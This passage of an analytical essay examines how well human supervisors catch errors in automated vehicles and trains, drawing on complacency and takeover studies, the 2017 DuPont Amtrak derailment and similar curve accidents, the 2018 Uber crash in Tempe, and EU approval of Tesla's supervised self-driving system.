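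On-road studies show people relaxing in this way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. By the end they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using its supervised driving system, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The institute published these corrected figures after finding errors in its coding of the video. The sample is small, and a driver can take both hands off the wheel and still watch the road. But the increase is a concern because supervisors usually have the most experience with the systems they trust most.

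In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues observed 12 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 40 minutes on British roads. Four of them were at some point mistaken about whether the system was on. One driver was testing whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself, and kept his hands just off the wheel, ready to take over. He did not notice that he had already switched it off with a slight touch, so for a short time nobody was steering, even though he was paying attention to the road.

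A driver can similarly be wrong about whether she or the car is controlling the speed. If she accidentally turns off the function that slows the car for the next limit and believes it is still on, she has no reason to brake.

Better automation can improve safety even if it makes supervisors complacent. Suppose a car misses one speed restriction in 100 and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of those errors. Together they miss one restriction in 1,000. If a new version of the car misses one in 1,000, the combined rate would be as bad as before only if the supervisor stopped catching errors altogether. If she missed 60 per cent of them, the combined rate would still improve, to about one in 1,700. But that gain is much smaller than the tenfold improvement in the car, and a company that assumed she still caught 90 per cent would expect one miss in 10,000.

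### How long it takes to respond

After noticing an error, a supervisor has to decide what to do, move her hands or feet to the controls and slow the car. Researchers often time these steps after a takeover request, an alert that tells the driver to resume control. A silent failure triggers no alert, so the response time also includes how long she takes to notice it. A wrong speed limit is a silent failure, so results for takeover requests are weak evidence of how quickly a supervisor will correct one.

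| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| "Stop" image appears (simulator) | 0.8–1.0 s on average |
| Car ahead brakes hard while automation controls the speed (simulator) | 1.0–1.3 s on average |
| Automated steering fails obviously, without an alert (simulator) | About 1–2 s |
| Automation fails unexpectedly (simulator) | 3.5 s |
| Tesla displays a message to hold the wheel (road) | More than 15 s on 7 of 20 occasions |

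De Winter and colleagues cite the 3.5-second figure from an earlier study by Young and Stanton. Their own results were about a second, and they suggest that expectation explains much of the difference, since their participants had to intervene so often. The last row comes from Banks and colleagues, whose drivers had already had their hands off the wheel for a minute when the message appeared. A purely visual alert gives no warning to a driver who is looking elsewhere, and on those seven occasions the driver responded only after the car added a sound, if at all.

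In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied how drivers respond when automated steering fails without warning. In each 15-second trial, a simulated car drove itself into a bend and then began to steer slightly too much or too little. Drivers took over by pulling a lever behind the wheel. The researchers varied the size of the steering error and, in some trials, gave drivers a memory task to occupy their minds.

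The researchers measured how many seconds the car was from leaving its lane when the driver took over. If the car would leave the lane *T* seconds after the failure and the driver responds after *R* seconds, this margin is *T − R*. It is more useful than response time alone, because a two-second response is soon enough when *T* is ten seconds but too late when *T* is one and a half.

Drivers responded more slowly to milder errors, though they also had more time to respond, so some of the delay did no harm. But responses varied a good deal, both between drivers and between trials for the same driver. When Mole and colleagues used this variation to simulate plausible failures, their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. A supervisor who responds fast enough on average may still sometimes respond too late.

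The same method works for a speed limit. Suppose a car is approaching roadworks at 50 mph, and its map doesn't include the temporary 30 mph limit there. To slow gently, at 2 m/s², it would have to start braking 80 metres before the sign. Hard braking, at 6 m/s², would take only 27 metres. If the car doesn't start slowing at 80 metres, the supervisor therefore has 53 metres, or about 2.4 seconds, to start braking hard and still meet the limit.

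If she brakes hard after two seconds, she reaches the sign at 30 mph or less. If she takes three seconds, she passes it at about 42 mph, and if she takes three and a half, at about 49. Some response times in the table are shorter than two seconds and others are longer. An alert driver who sees the sign and expects trouble can probably slow down in time, but one who takes as long as Young and Stanton's participants will enter the roadworks at almost full speed.

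More warning time helps people notice hazards as well as reach the controls. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which drivers detected 49 per cent of hazards when they had six seconds to take over and 29 per cent when they had three. In another study it cites, automation switched off without warning and 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane. Some drivers strayed from the lane even when they had been watching the road.

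Hands-free driving adds a further delay. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the automation reached its limits in a bend, and none of the 32 participants controlled the car safely. The study identified "hands-on time", the time it takes to get hold of the wheel, as a separate part of the response. A foot resting on the floor rather than near the brake pedal would presumably cause a similar delay.

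### Supervisors in another building

A remote supervisor has all of these delays, plus the time it takes for video to reach her and for her command to reach the vehicle. If transmission adds 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 mph travels an extra four metres. That delay is small compared with a response of two or three seconds. She also can't feel the car accelerate, and the video may be poor.

Very few published studies measure how quickly remote supervisors react to silent failures. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, used data from public streets in Las Vegas, but they studied people driving remotely rather than watching. The drivers' control of the car improved with up to 600 km of experience. Their average speed rose mainly over the first 300 km and levelled off after 400 km, at roughly 21 to 25 km/h. Detailed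 training in the local roads also helped. Two of the researchers work for Vay, the company whose system they evaluated, so an independent test would be useful.

These results show that people can learn to drive well over a video link, but not that someone who has watched an uneventful video for an hour will notice that the car has missed a speed sign.

A supervisor is much less likely to notice a broken limit and respond in time when she is watching several vehicles. Suppose she monitors ten cars and looks at each for three seconds in turn. If one starts speeding at a random moment, she will take about 12 seconds on average to look at it, and she must then recognise the error. At 50 mph the car would travel about 270 metres in those 12 seconds, far more than it needs to slow down for roadworks. Software that flags suspicious vehicles could shorten the wait, but she would then depend on the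 software to detect the breach.

### When people do better

People can supervise well when a failure is obvious and they expect it. They responded within a second or two to most of the steering failures that Mole and colleagues reviewed, even though no alarm sounded. De Winter's participants avoided almost every pedestrian. These results strongly support keeping a person involved where the danger is visible, such as a child near the road, but give weaker support for relying on that person to notice a wrong number in a database.

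Giving the supervisor part of the driving task may help more. In de Winter's second experiment, drivers who controlled the speed while the car steered braked for the stop image in 0.79 seconds on average. Those who steered while the car controlled the speed took 1.00 seconds. The researchers suggest that the first group was faster because their feet were near the pedals and they were already thinking about speed. The difference is a fifth of a second, so it would rarely decide whether a car meets a limit. But a person who sets the speed doesn't have to guess what the car will do, which removes much of the difficulty of noticing an error.

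The same experiment had five collisions with a braking car ahead, all among drivers who steered while the car controlled the speed. These drivers followed more closely than manual drivers, which left them less time to respond. Drivers whose car controlled both steering and speed followed just as closely and had no collisions, so following distance alone doesn't explain the collisions.

Airline pilots also supervise automation successfully, but they have more time to respond than drivers do. In Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, the psychologist Ben Morrison notes that pilots may have several minutes to find a problem and take control, while drivers have seconds. Pilots also retrain when they get new automation. A car company could offer similar training, but drivers would still have much less time to respond to a change in the speed limit.

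### Do the results apply to professionals?

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little practice at supervising automation. Safety drivers should do better than the average participant, because their employer can choose careful people, train them on its system and limit their shifts. The drivers also know that a mistake could kill someone, a risk that no simulator can imitate.

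Safety drivers' conditions are worse in other respects. Experiments usually last less than an hour, with failures every few minutes, whereas a safety driver may work for months before the car makes a dangerous error. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* notes that changes seen within ten minutes in a simulator might take longer to appear in a real car, where driving is more engaging. They could still appear during a shift, which lasts for hours.

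The limited evidence on professionals is mixed. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 26 safety drivers, who said they often braked, steered or took over early because they had learned where the software was weak. Acting early is a sensible way to avoid late responses, but it works better for errors that recur in the same places than for a temporary limit that appeared overnight. According to de Winter and colleagues, however, Google removed the steering wheel and pedals from its prototypes after finding that its test drivers were not a reliable backup.

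Train drivers can acknowledge a warning out of habit, and they can also respond out of habit to devices that check whether they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites studies in which drivers learned to operate these devices so automatically that they could keep doing so when they were no longer properly aware of their surroundings.

A good driving record is weak evidence that the same person would supervise well. British train drivers pass only about one red signal in 25,000 to 43,000, whereas de Winter's participants missed 25 per cent of failures, but the tasks were different. Train drivers approach every signal expecting to act on it, and have warnings and some automatic braking to help them. De Winter's participants had to notice that a machine which usually acted for them had stopped doing so.

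The simulator results probably apply to professionals in their general direction, but not in their exact percentages. Similar lapses appear in laboratory tasks, on public roads and in train cabs. However, De Winter and colleagues found that drivers swerved more in their simulators than drivers usually do on real roads, and they warn against applying the absolute figures to real driving.

A company could measure how often its safety drivers fail to correct a broken speed limit. On a closed track, it could secretly remove some speed limits from the car's map and count how often the driver slowed the car in time. If a driver corrected all of 300 errors, the company could be 95 per cent confident that she misses fewer than 1 per cent under those conditions. It would have to spread the errors over many ordinary shifts, because a driver who meets several in an afternoon will soon start looking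 for them.

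## Do signs, training and a second crew member make up for missing enforcement?

Unlike a supervisor, a train driver controls the speed himself. Without automatic enforcement, he can still enter a curve too fast, even with a sign beside the track, training on the route and a colleague in the cab. The driver of Amtrak train 501 had all three when he approached the 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, on 18 December 2017. His train entered the curve at 78 mph and derailed, and several coaches fell from a bridge onto a motorway. Three passengers died and 65 other people were injured.

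### What the engineer at DuPont missed

The engineer knew about the curve. Two days earlier he had scored 100 per cent in a written exam on the route, which included a question about the curve's speed limit. A supervisor phoned him that morning to remind him of it and advised him to slow down early. NTSB investigators found that he was rested and sober and was not using a phone. He told them, "I knew the curve was there. I was planning for the curve."

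He planned to brake at a signal one mile before the curve. Slowing from 79 mph would have required only gentle braking, about 0.33 m/s². But he had to recognise the signal in the dark, on a line where he had driven a train in that direction only once. He had driven it twice in the other direction and ridden as an observer seven to ten times, always at night.

The cab had sound and video recorders, so the NTSB could reconstruct the last 91 seconds:

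| Time | Distance to the curve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7:32:16 | 2 miles | The train passes the advance sign for the 30 mph limit. The engineer is looking ahead but later doesn't recall the sign. |
| 7:32:26 | 1.8 miles | He looks towards milepost 18 as he passes it, but doesn't take it in. |
| About 7:33:00 | 1 mile | He misses the sign at the signal where he planned to brake. |
| 7:33:20 | 0.6 miles | An alarm sounds, and he brakes lightly. |
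| 7:33:41 | 0.1 miles | He says, "We just tripped the overspeed." |
| 7:33:47 | 0 | The train enters the curve. |

He told investigators that he hadn't been looking for the advance sign because it was too far from the curve to matter to him. The two-mile distance was meant for freight trains, but they already ran more slowly on this stretch, and the sign applied only to passenger trains. No train there needed the warning so early, and an engineer who read it had to remember it for another 46 seconds before braking.

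The numbers on milepost 18 became readable only about four seconds before the train reached it. The sign at the signal was harder to read, even as the train passed it, because it was white and stood in front of a silver equipment hut that reflected the train's headlight. When the engineer later saw the signal at the curve, he mistook it for the one a mile earlier.

He had lost track of where he was, so knowing about the curve didn't help him. Engineers who know a line well use bridges and buildings to judge their position. The train had just passed under three road bridges, but he hadn't yet learned to use them as landmarks. Even one of Amtrak's training supervisors told investigators that he had no good marker for when to slow down.

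The colleague beside him was a conductor making his first trip over the line to learn the route. Both men thought the conductor had little to do besides call out signals. The speedometer on his side had gone blank, as it does after a while, and he did not press the button to light it again. The NTSB did not find his behaviour surprising, but thought even a newcomer could have helped look for the sign at the signal.

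### An alarm about a different limit

The alarm sounds when the locomotive exceeds 82 mph, regardless of any curve ahead. The train had drifted above the line's general limit of 79 mph and set it off. If the engineer had kept to 79 mph all the way to the curve, he would have heard no alarm.

He had never heard this alarm on the new type of locomotive he was driving. He spent most of the next 20 seconds looking at the screens instead of the track to find out what it meant. By the time he recognised it, he was about five seconds from the curve.

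Rearranging the earlier braking formula gives the deceleration he needed:

b = (v² − v_t²) / 2d

Here *v* is 82 mph, *v_t* is 30 mph and *d* is the distance the train would cover in the time left. The last column of the table assumes emergency braking at 1.2 m/s², about the maximum for a passenger train.

| Time left | Distance left | Deceleration needed | Speed at the curve with emergency braking |
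|---|---|---|---|
| 27 s (alarm sounds) | 990 m | 0.6 m/s² | 30 mph or less |
| 20 s | 730 m | 0.8 m/s² | 30 mph or less |
| 10 s | 370 m | 1.6 m/s² | 48 mph |
| 5 s (engineer recognises the alarm) | 180 m | 3.2 m/s² | 67 mph |

When the alarm sounded, firm ordinary braking would still have been enough. Emergency braking would have worked until about 13 seconds before the curve, which gave him roughly 14 seconds to decide, or about 12 allowing for the 1.6 per cent downhill slope. But he never used the emergency brake, and the train slowed only from 83 to 78 mph.

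A warning about one limit can therefore make a driver more likely to break another. An engineer who understood the alarm at once might have slowed to 79 mph and looked up in time to notice the curve, but he might also have thought he had dealt with the problem. Positive train control (PTC) would have warned him about the curve itself before braking the train.

### How the danger stayed in the hazard log

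Sound Transit, the public transport agency that owned the track, had listed derailment from excess speed on curves in its hazard log more than two years earlier. In April 2015 its staff rated the risk "unacceptable", which meant they had to reduce it. The only measure in place was the timetable, which gave drivers the speed limit.

They proposed to design and inspect the track to federal standards and to add PTC later. These measures lowered the remaining risk to "undesirable", a level that senior managers were allowed to accept. But good track makes a curve safe only at its permitted speed, and it doesn't help a driver who doesn't know where he is on the route. Almost all of the reduction in this risk therefore depended on PTC.

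PTC then fell behind schedule. By December 2017 Sound Transit had installed the equipment beside the track and on the locomotives but was still connecting it to the dispatching system. Nobody revised the log entry to reflect the delay. Sound Transit added the timetable to the list of controls and marked the hazard "Completed Accepted", although its own safety plan ranked procedures and training as the weakest kind of protection.

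Its rules let staff write an exception report and put a temporary measure in place if a project was nearly finished but a safety measure was not. They could also have delayed the service until PTC worked, which the NTSB thought would have been ideal. A simple precaution would be to count a measure only from the day it works, and to reopen its entry whenever that day is postponed.

Other organisations could have noticed the gap. Amtrak ran the trains, the state's transport department sponsored the service, and the freight railroad BNSF prepared the timetable. The Federal Railroad Administration carried out 34 inspections before the line opened, but none covered Sound Transit's safety certification. At a public hearing, NTSB board member Earl Weener asked representatives of the organisations who had been responsible for protecting trains at the curve, and nobody answered.

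### Why the curve had no crew focus zone

A crew focus zone relies on the conductor as a low-cost substitute for automatic enforcement. At least a mile before the speed limit falls by more than 20 mph, the conductor has to remind the engineer of the lower limit. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge the reminder, the conductor has to act, presumably by applying the emergency brake.

This is a better safeguard than a sign, because nothing checks whether anyone has read a sign. A reminder one mile before the DuPont curve would have given the engineer, traveling at 79 mph, about 15 seconds to respond before he needed to brake at 0.5 m/s². It would also have come before the alarm distracted him.

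The procedure also has weaknesses. The conductor usually rides in the coaches, so he has to look out a side window to work out where the train is, perhaps using the same mileposts that the engineer might miss. An engineer may also learn to acknowledge the reminder without thinking, as British train drivers can when they press the button that silences a warning horn.

The line had a crew focus zone at another place, where the limit for northbound trains fell from 75 to 35 mph. Sound Transit had not created one at the DuPont curve because its own trains didn't run that far and its managers thought Amtrak was responsible for doing so. Amtrak planned to add one in January, several weeks after the service began. Two Amtrak supervisors had noticed that the curve needed protection of this kind but did not tell senior managers.

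A 2015 law required passenger railroads to identify every place with such a large drop in speed and plan how to protect it. Railroads submitted their plans in 2016, before the improved line opened, and the Federal Railroad Administration did not ask them for updates, so no railroad's plan included the DuPont curve.

### Four other trains that took a curve too fast

The DuPont engineer was new to the line, so more practice might have prevented his accident. Comparing it with four other accidents shows how much a lack of practice explains.

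| Accident | Limit before the curve | Limit in the curve | Speed at the curve | Signs and other cues | People in the cab | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spuyten Duyvil, New York, 2013 | 70 mph | 30 mph | 82 mph | No use to a sleeping driver | Driver | Enforcement of the curve's limit |
| Santiago de Compostela, Spain, 2013 | 124 mph | 50 mph | 111 mph | Limit in the timetable, no advance sign | Driver | ETCS ended before the curve |
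| Philadelphia, 2015 | 80 mph | 50 mph | 106 mph | Mostly the driver's memory | Driver | Enforcement in the other direction only |
| Sandilands, London, 2016 | 50 mph | 12 mph | 45 mph | Sign at the start of the curve | Driver | Automatic braking for excess speed |
| DuPont, 2017 | 79 mph | 30 mph | 78 mph | Signs two miles before the curve and at its start | Driver and a conductor learning the route | PTC not yet working |

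In the Spuyten Duyvil accident in the Bronx, the engineer fell asleep. NTSB's *Metro-North rail accident* gives his speed as 82 mph. This was also above the limit on the approach, which *Investigators Search for Cause of Fatal Metro-North Train Derailment* (Mohney, Margolin and colleagues, 2013) reports as 70 mph. An attentive colleague might have prevented the derailment if they had known the curve was coming.

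About 80 people died at Santiago de Compostela. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor about a station further along the route, and the call ended seconds before the curve. In this case, the involvement of a colleague outside the cab made things worse.

The Philadelphia derailment is the strongest evidence against relying on practice. The engineer had driven through the curve hundreds of times, and Amtrak had trained him to deal with distractions. NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188 Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, May 12, 2015* (2016) reports that he listened to six minutes of radio traffic about a nearby train with a shattered windscreen. He then accelerated to 106 mph, as he normally would on a section with a limit of 110. There was a section with that limit two miles further on, after a bend much like the one he had just passed, so he may have confused the two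 bends. Three seconds after he applied the emergency brakes, the train was still doing 102 mph, and eight passengers died in the derailment.

This explanation is only probable. The engineer had a concussion and could not remember the last moments before the derailment, and no camera had recorded him. Weener pointed out that the explanation is partly contradicted by the engineer's statement that he had known where he was shortly before the curve.

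Amtrak had already fitted enforcement on this curve for westbound trains, but not for eastbound ones like this. It calculated that a train would overturn there at 98 mph. Westbound trains could approach at 110 mph, so a driver who forgot to brake would derail. Eastbound trains had an approach limit of 80 mph, and Amtrak assumed that a driver who forgot to brake would enter the curve no faster than that. This reasoning was correct for a driver who does nothing, but this driver sped up. The trains at Spuyten Duyvil and DuPont had also exceeded both the approach limit and the curve limit. Engineers who decide which curves to protect should therefore consider how far above the approach limit a train could be travelling.

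The NTSB's board voted three to one to name the engineer's speed as the probable cause and the lack of PTC as a contributing factor. Robert Sumwalt compared PTC to a tightrope walker's safety net, whose absence does not cause the fall. Bella Dinh-Zarr, who was outvoted, argued that people will always make mistakes and that the purpose of naming a cause is to prevent the next accident. Sumwalt is right about what started the accident, but Dinh-Zarr's view is more useful to a railway deciding how to spend its money. After DuPont, the board listed Sound Transit's failure to protect the curve before the engineer's lack of training.

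### A sign in the wrong place

A tram overturned on a sharp curve at Sandilands, in south London, killing seven passengers. The only marker of the 20 km/h limit was a sign at the start of the curve, according to *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The tram passed the sign at 73 km/h. The driver had probably lost awareness for a short time. No other staff were on board, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Croydon tram was travelling over three times speed limit, RAIB finds* (2016).

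A tram travelling at the permitted 80 km/h had to start full ordinary braking 180 metres before the sign to obey it, according to London Reconnections' *Initial RAIB Report on Tram Accident Released*, which means decelerating at about 1.3 m/s². RAIB's simulations showed that a tram would derail in the curve above 49 km/h, according to RailUK. At the same rate of deceleration, a driver had to start braking at least 120 metres before the sign to get below that speed. A driver who first noticed the sign from 100 metres away would enter the curve at about 55 km/h and derail, unless he used stronger emergency braking.

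So a driver who was already slowing down could use the sign to confirm the limit, but one who had forgotten the curve would see it too late. The sign at DuPont came too early. A useful warning sign has to stand just before the point where the driver needs to brake, and that point depends on the type of train.

According to ORR, after the accident British tram operators looked for similar places on their routes and added or moved signs, and Croydon lowered its top speed from 80 to 70 km/h. In this example, the lower speed shortens the braking distance from 180 to 135 metres and lets a driver start braking as late as 75 metres before the sign without derailing. This gives an inattentive driver some extra time even if he misses every sign, provided he keeps to the new top speed.

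Sound Transit had listed the hazard and then lost track of it, but RAIB found that the operators at Croydon had never properly understood that a tram could overturn on a curve. In July 2023 a court fined Transport for London and the company that ran the trams a total of £14 million after both pleaded guilty to safety offences, according to ORR's *Sandilands tram incident*.

### Restrictions that drivers have no time to learn

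Training teaches a driver the permanent features of a route. He can't practise for a restriction that a repair crew set up the night before, so he depends on a written notice and signs.

In Britain, staff put one board at braking distance before a temporary speed restriction, another where it starts and a third where it ends. If the restriction is too recent to appear in the printed notice, they add an emergency board with flashing lights further out. This is sensible because a driver who doesn't expect a restriction needs a more conspicuous sign.

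Drivers still miss these boards. RAIB has investigated several cases, including one in October 2018 when a passenger train ran through an emergency restriction near Sandy, in Bedfordshire, far above the permitted speed. The portable magnet placed with many of the boards sets off the same horn as a caution signal, so a driver who is thinking about signals may silence it without realising that it was for a speed limit.

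The DuPont engineer had exceeded a temporary speed restriction by about 10 mph earlier in the same trip, on a stretch of line he knew well. The NTSB could not tell whether he had missed the restriction or misjudged his speed.

Temporary signs also depend more on the people who put them up. If a permanent sign is missing or in the wrong place, hundreds of drivers will pass the spot and one of them will probably report it. A temporary sign may stand for only a weekend, so a mistake may endanger the first driver to pass, before anyone has reported it.

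### Does a second person in the cab help?

American railroads and unions have argued for years about whether every train needs at least two crew members. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, on the principle that a single mistake should never be enough to cause an accident. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, and a court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the agency issued a final rule that generally requires two people but allows exceptions, such as when a railroad obtains approval after assessing the risks.

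The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the engineers' union, told the NTSB that a second qualified person in the cab would have prevented the Philadelphia derailment. The NTSB said the union did not explain why. The argument is still plausible, because a second person paying less attention to the radio might have asked why the train was speeding up. Railroads reply that there is no data showing two-person crews are safer, and that PTC now catches the mistakes a second person was supposed to catch.

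The benefit of a second crew member depends on how many of the engineer's errors she corrects. Suppose an engineer misses a speed restriction once in 100,000 approaches. If the conductor catches nine in ten of these errors in time, together they miss one in a million. If she catches half, they miss one in 200,000. She would have to catch 199 of every 200 errors to match a PTC system that overruns its target in one of every 200 stops it has to make.

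A second crew member can't catch the engineer's mistake if the same thing distracts both of them or if she doesn't know the line. The conductor at DuPont had never travelled on the line before. A colleague can also distract the engineer. In 1996 a commuter train ran past a signal in Silver Spring, Maryland, and hit another train. The NTSB concluded that the commuter train's engineer had apparently forgotten the previous signal while dealing with several other tasks, including conversation in the cab.

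Some people notice a danger but don't act on it. In 1973 the engineer of a freight train became incapacitated, and the train ran into the back of another in a yard at Indio, California. A brakeman had enough warning to prevent the collision but did not. Since then the NTSB has repeatedly asked railroads to teach crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge a colleague who is making a mistake. Amtrak already taught it before the DuPont derailment, which suggests that a course has little effect if the crew still believe that one of them is only there to watch.

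Neither side of the debate over crew size has good statistics. The Federal Railroad Administration conceded in 2016 that it could not say whether one-person crews were generally safer or less safe than larger ones. Its accident form recorded how many crew members were on the train, but not how many were in the cab. The Philadelphia train had a conductor and assistant conductors in its coaches, but the engineer was alone in the cab, so a rule requiring a second crew member anywhere on the train would have made no difference.

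The NTSB asked the agency to add the missing number to the form. That would help, but it still wouldn't show how many trips each kind of crew makes without an accident. Even with both figures, a comparison could mislead, because passenger trains with one person in the cab often run on lines with better signalling than those used by freight trains with two.

The NTSB also listed at least 12 accidents between 2005 and 2013 in which both members of a two-person crew failed to obey a signal or an instruction. A second person therefore doesn't always prevent such failures. But we can't conclude from the list that a second person makes no difference, because nearly all American freight trains carried two people at the time, so almost any freight accident would have involved a two-person crew. The list also excludes accidents that conductors prevented.

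### What better signs and training can achieve

The NTSB thought the DuPont engineer might have braked if a conspicuous sign had stood at the signal he was looking for. On roads, warning signs often have a small plate beneath them showing the distance to the hazard, such as "1 MILE". The NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether such signs would work on railways (recommendation R-19-008). It also asked Amtrak to work with the owners of the track it uses to check that signs are easy to see and in the right places (R-19-023).

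These are good, inexpensive recommendations. They would help a driver who is awake and looking for the sign, as the DuPont engineer was. They might have helped at Philadelphia, where the engineer was awake but had probably lost his place. They would not have helped at Spuyten Duyvil, where the engineer had fallen asleep.

A moving map in the cab could help a driver who has lost his place more than a sign could, because he can check it at any time. After the Philadelphia derailment, the NTSB recommended a display of the train's position and route on lines that would not get PTC. The Federal Railroad Administration replied in 2019 that the need was "dubious" and that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The NTSB objected that phones and tablets already have such maps, and Amtrak had by then demonstrated its own app. The agency seems to have had a much more elaborate device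 in mind. A map on a tablet doesn't need to be as reliable as a braking system if it only supplements the signs, although a driver may come to depend on it anyway.

At DuPont, training would probably have helped most with the engineer's response to the alarm. An engineer can learn in a simulator what an overspeed alarm sounds like and how to respond, without breaking a limit on a real train. If the DuPont engineer had recognised the alarm within five seconds, he would have had more than 20 seconds left to look at the track. The NTSB recommended simulator training on any unfamiliar locomotive. Training someone not to forget is harder. The NTSB has suggested that drivers pause after an interruption and remind themselves what they were about to do, but a driver who doesn't realise that he has lost his place has no reason to pause.

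In the same report, the NTSB asked the regulator to ban passenger trains from new or rebuilt lines until PTC was working. It evidently regarded signs and training as additions to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

That conclusion is based on accidents, which leave out every driver who read a sign and slowed down, so they can't show how often signs, training or a colleague fail. The DuPont train was on the line's first regular run, but engineers had already taken the same curve safely on training trips, so the accident doesn't show that signs nearly always fail.

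Railroads with PTC could measure how much a better sign helps. They could put distance plates before a randomly chosen half of their curves and compare how often PTC has to warn drivers in each group. Drivers might brake later because they expect the warning, but that should affect both groups about equally. Suppose drivers trigger a warning once in 1,000 approaches and the plates halve that rate. After 100,000 approaches to each group, the railroad would expect 100 warnings without the plates and 50 with them, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Five curves in each group, each with 40,000 trains a year, would provide enough approaches in six months. If the railroad instead counted accidents that happen once in ten million approaches, it would need 5,000 years to collect the same numbers.

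## Does a responsible driver keep a supervised car within its limits?

On 18 March 2018 an automated test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, and employed the driver to supervise it. The crash shows how one person with that responsibility supervised a car approaching a visible hazard, but not whether she would have noticed the car breaking a speed limit, which is probably harder to see than a person in the road.

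In the crash described in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph shortly before impact. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

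At 45 mph a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and braking at 7 m/s² stops it in about 29 metres. A driver who saw the pedestrian when the system did could have taken two and a half seconds to respond and still stopped with over 30 metres to spare. A person might have seen her later than the sensors did because it was night, although the road had street lights. By the time the safety driver looked up, the pedestrian was about 20 metres away, and even instant braking would have slowed the car only to about 25 mph before it reached her.

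The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving. That system was not designed to brake hard in an emergency. Uber wanted to avoid erratic braking and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the system alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to respond. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, but the result suggests that the braking Uber disabled would probably have saved the pedestrian's life.

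The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before letting a company test on public roads.

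Uber later left the Volvo's emergency braking on during tests, put a second person in each car and used cameras to check in real time that safety drivers were watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Being responsible for the car did not stop this safety driver from looking at her phone. But one crash can't show how many other safety drivers put their phones away because they knew they were responsible. A camera in the car recorded the driver, so Uber could soon have learned how often its drivers looked away by having a manager watch a randomly chosen hour of video from each driver every week.

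### Approval on the basis that the driver is responsible

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driving system for city streets and motorways, gives ordinary owners a similar job. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026, according to Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación*. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which lets one country provisionally approve technology that does not comply with existing rules. Other EU countries can then recognise the approval. RDW had examined the system for more than a year and a half, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions over 1,000 RDW test runs.

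Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed by June, and UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* lists nine such countries by early November. Italy, the largest so far, began a rollout later that month. At the start of September, Tesla said over 70,000 customers were using the system, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*.

The authorities that approved FSD have relied heavily on the driver's legal responsibility. RDW states that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". Denmark's road authority said that drivers are fully responsible, including for keeping to speed limits, according to Reuters' *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). An Estonian official said that speeding was still a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because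 the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

Before Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, gave its approval, its transport department questioned whether untrained customers would react correctly when the car suddenly needed them to take over. The minister, Annick De Ridder, argued that the much larger Dutch test programme was reassurance enough, newmobility.news reports. But those tests are better evidence of how well the car drives than of how customers respond, unless the people in the test cars were ordinary customers too.

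The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) thinks the approvals rest on a mistaken view of people. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that people supervise a system less well the more capable it appears, and that a driver who is still legally responsible becomes "a passive monitor". FSD tracks drivers' eyes and eventually locks them out if they keep looking away. ETSC accepts that this helps but doubts that it solves the problem. The experiments on automation complacency support ETSC's view in general, although none tested this version of FSD.

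Tesla has published evidence that its customers pay attention. Its *Article 39*, a collection of studies supporting its application, covers 513 million lane changes by cars using FSD in North America. In 2.5 per cent of them, or nearly 13 million, the car had warned the driver about inattention in the previous seven seconds. That share is small, but it leaves out any inattention that the monitoring failed to detect. In Tesla's European test cars, more than 90 per cent of drivers checked a mirror, a window or the screen before the car crossed the lane marking, but those drivers worked for Tesla's test programme. Checking a mirror before a lane change also doesn't show that the driver has checked the speed limit.

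### Speeding by choice and speeding with the traffic

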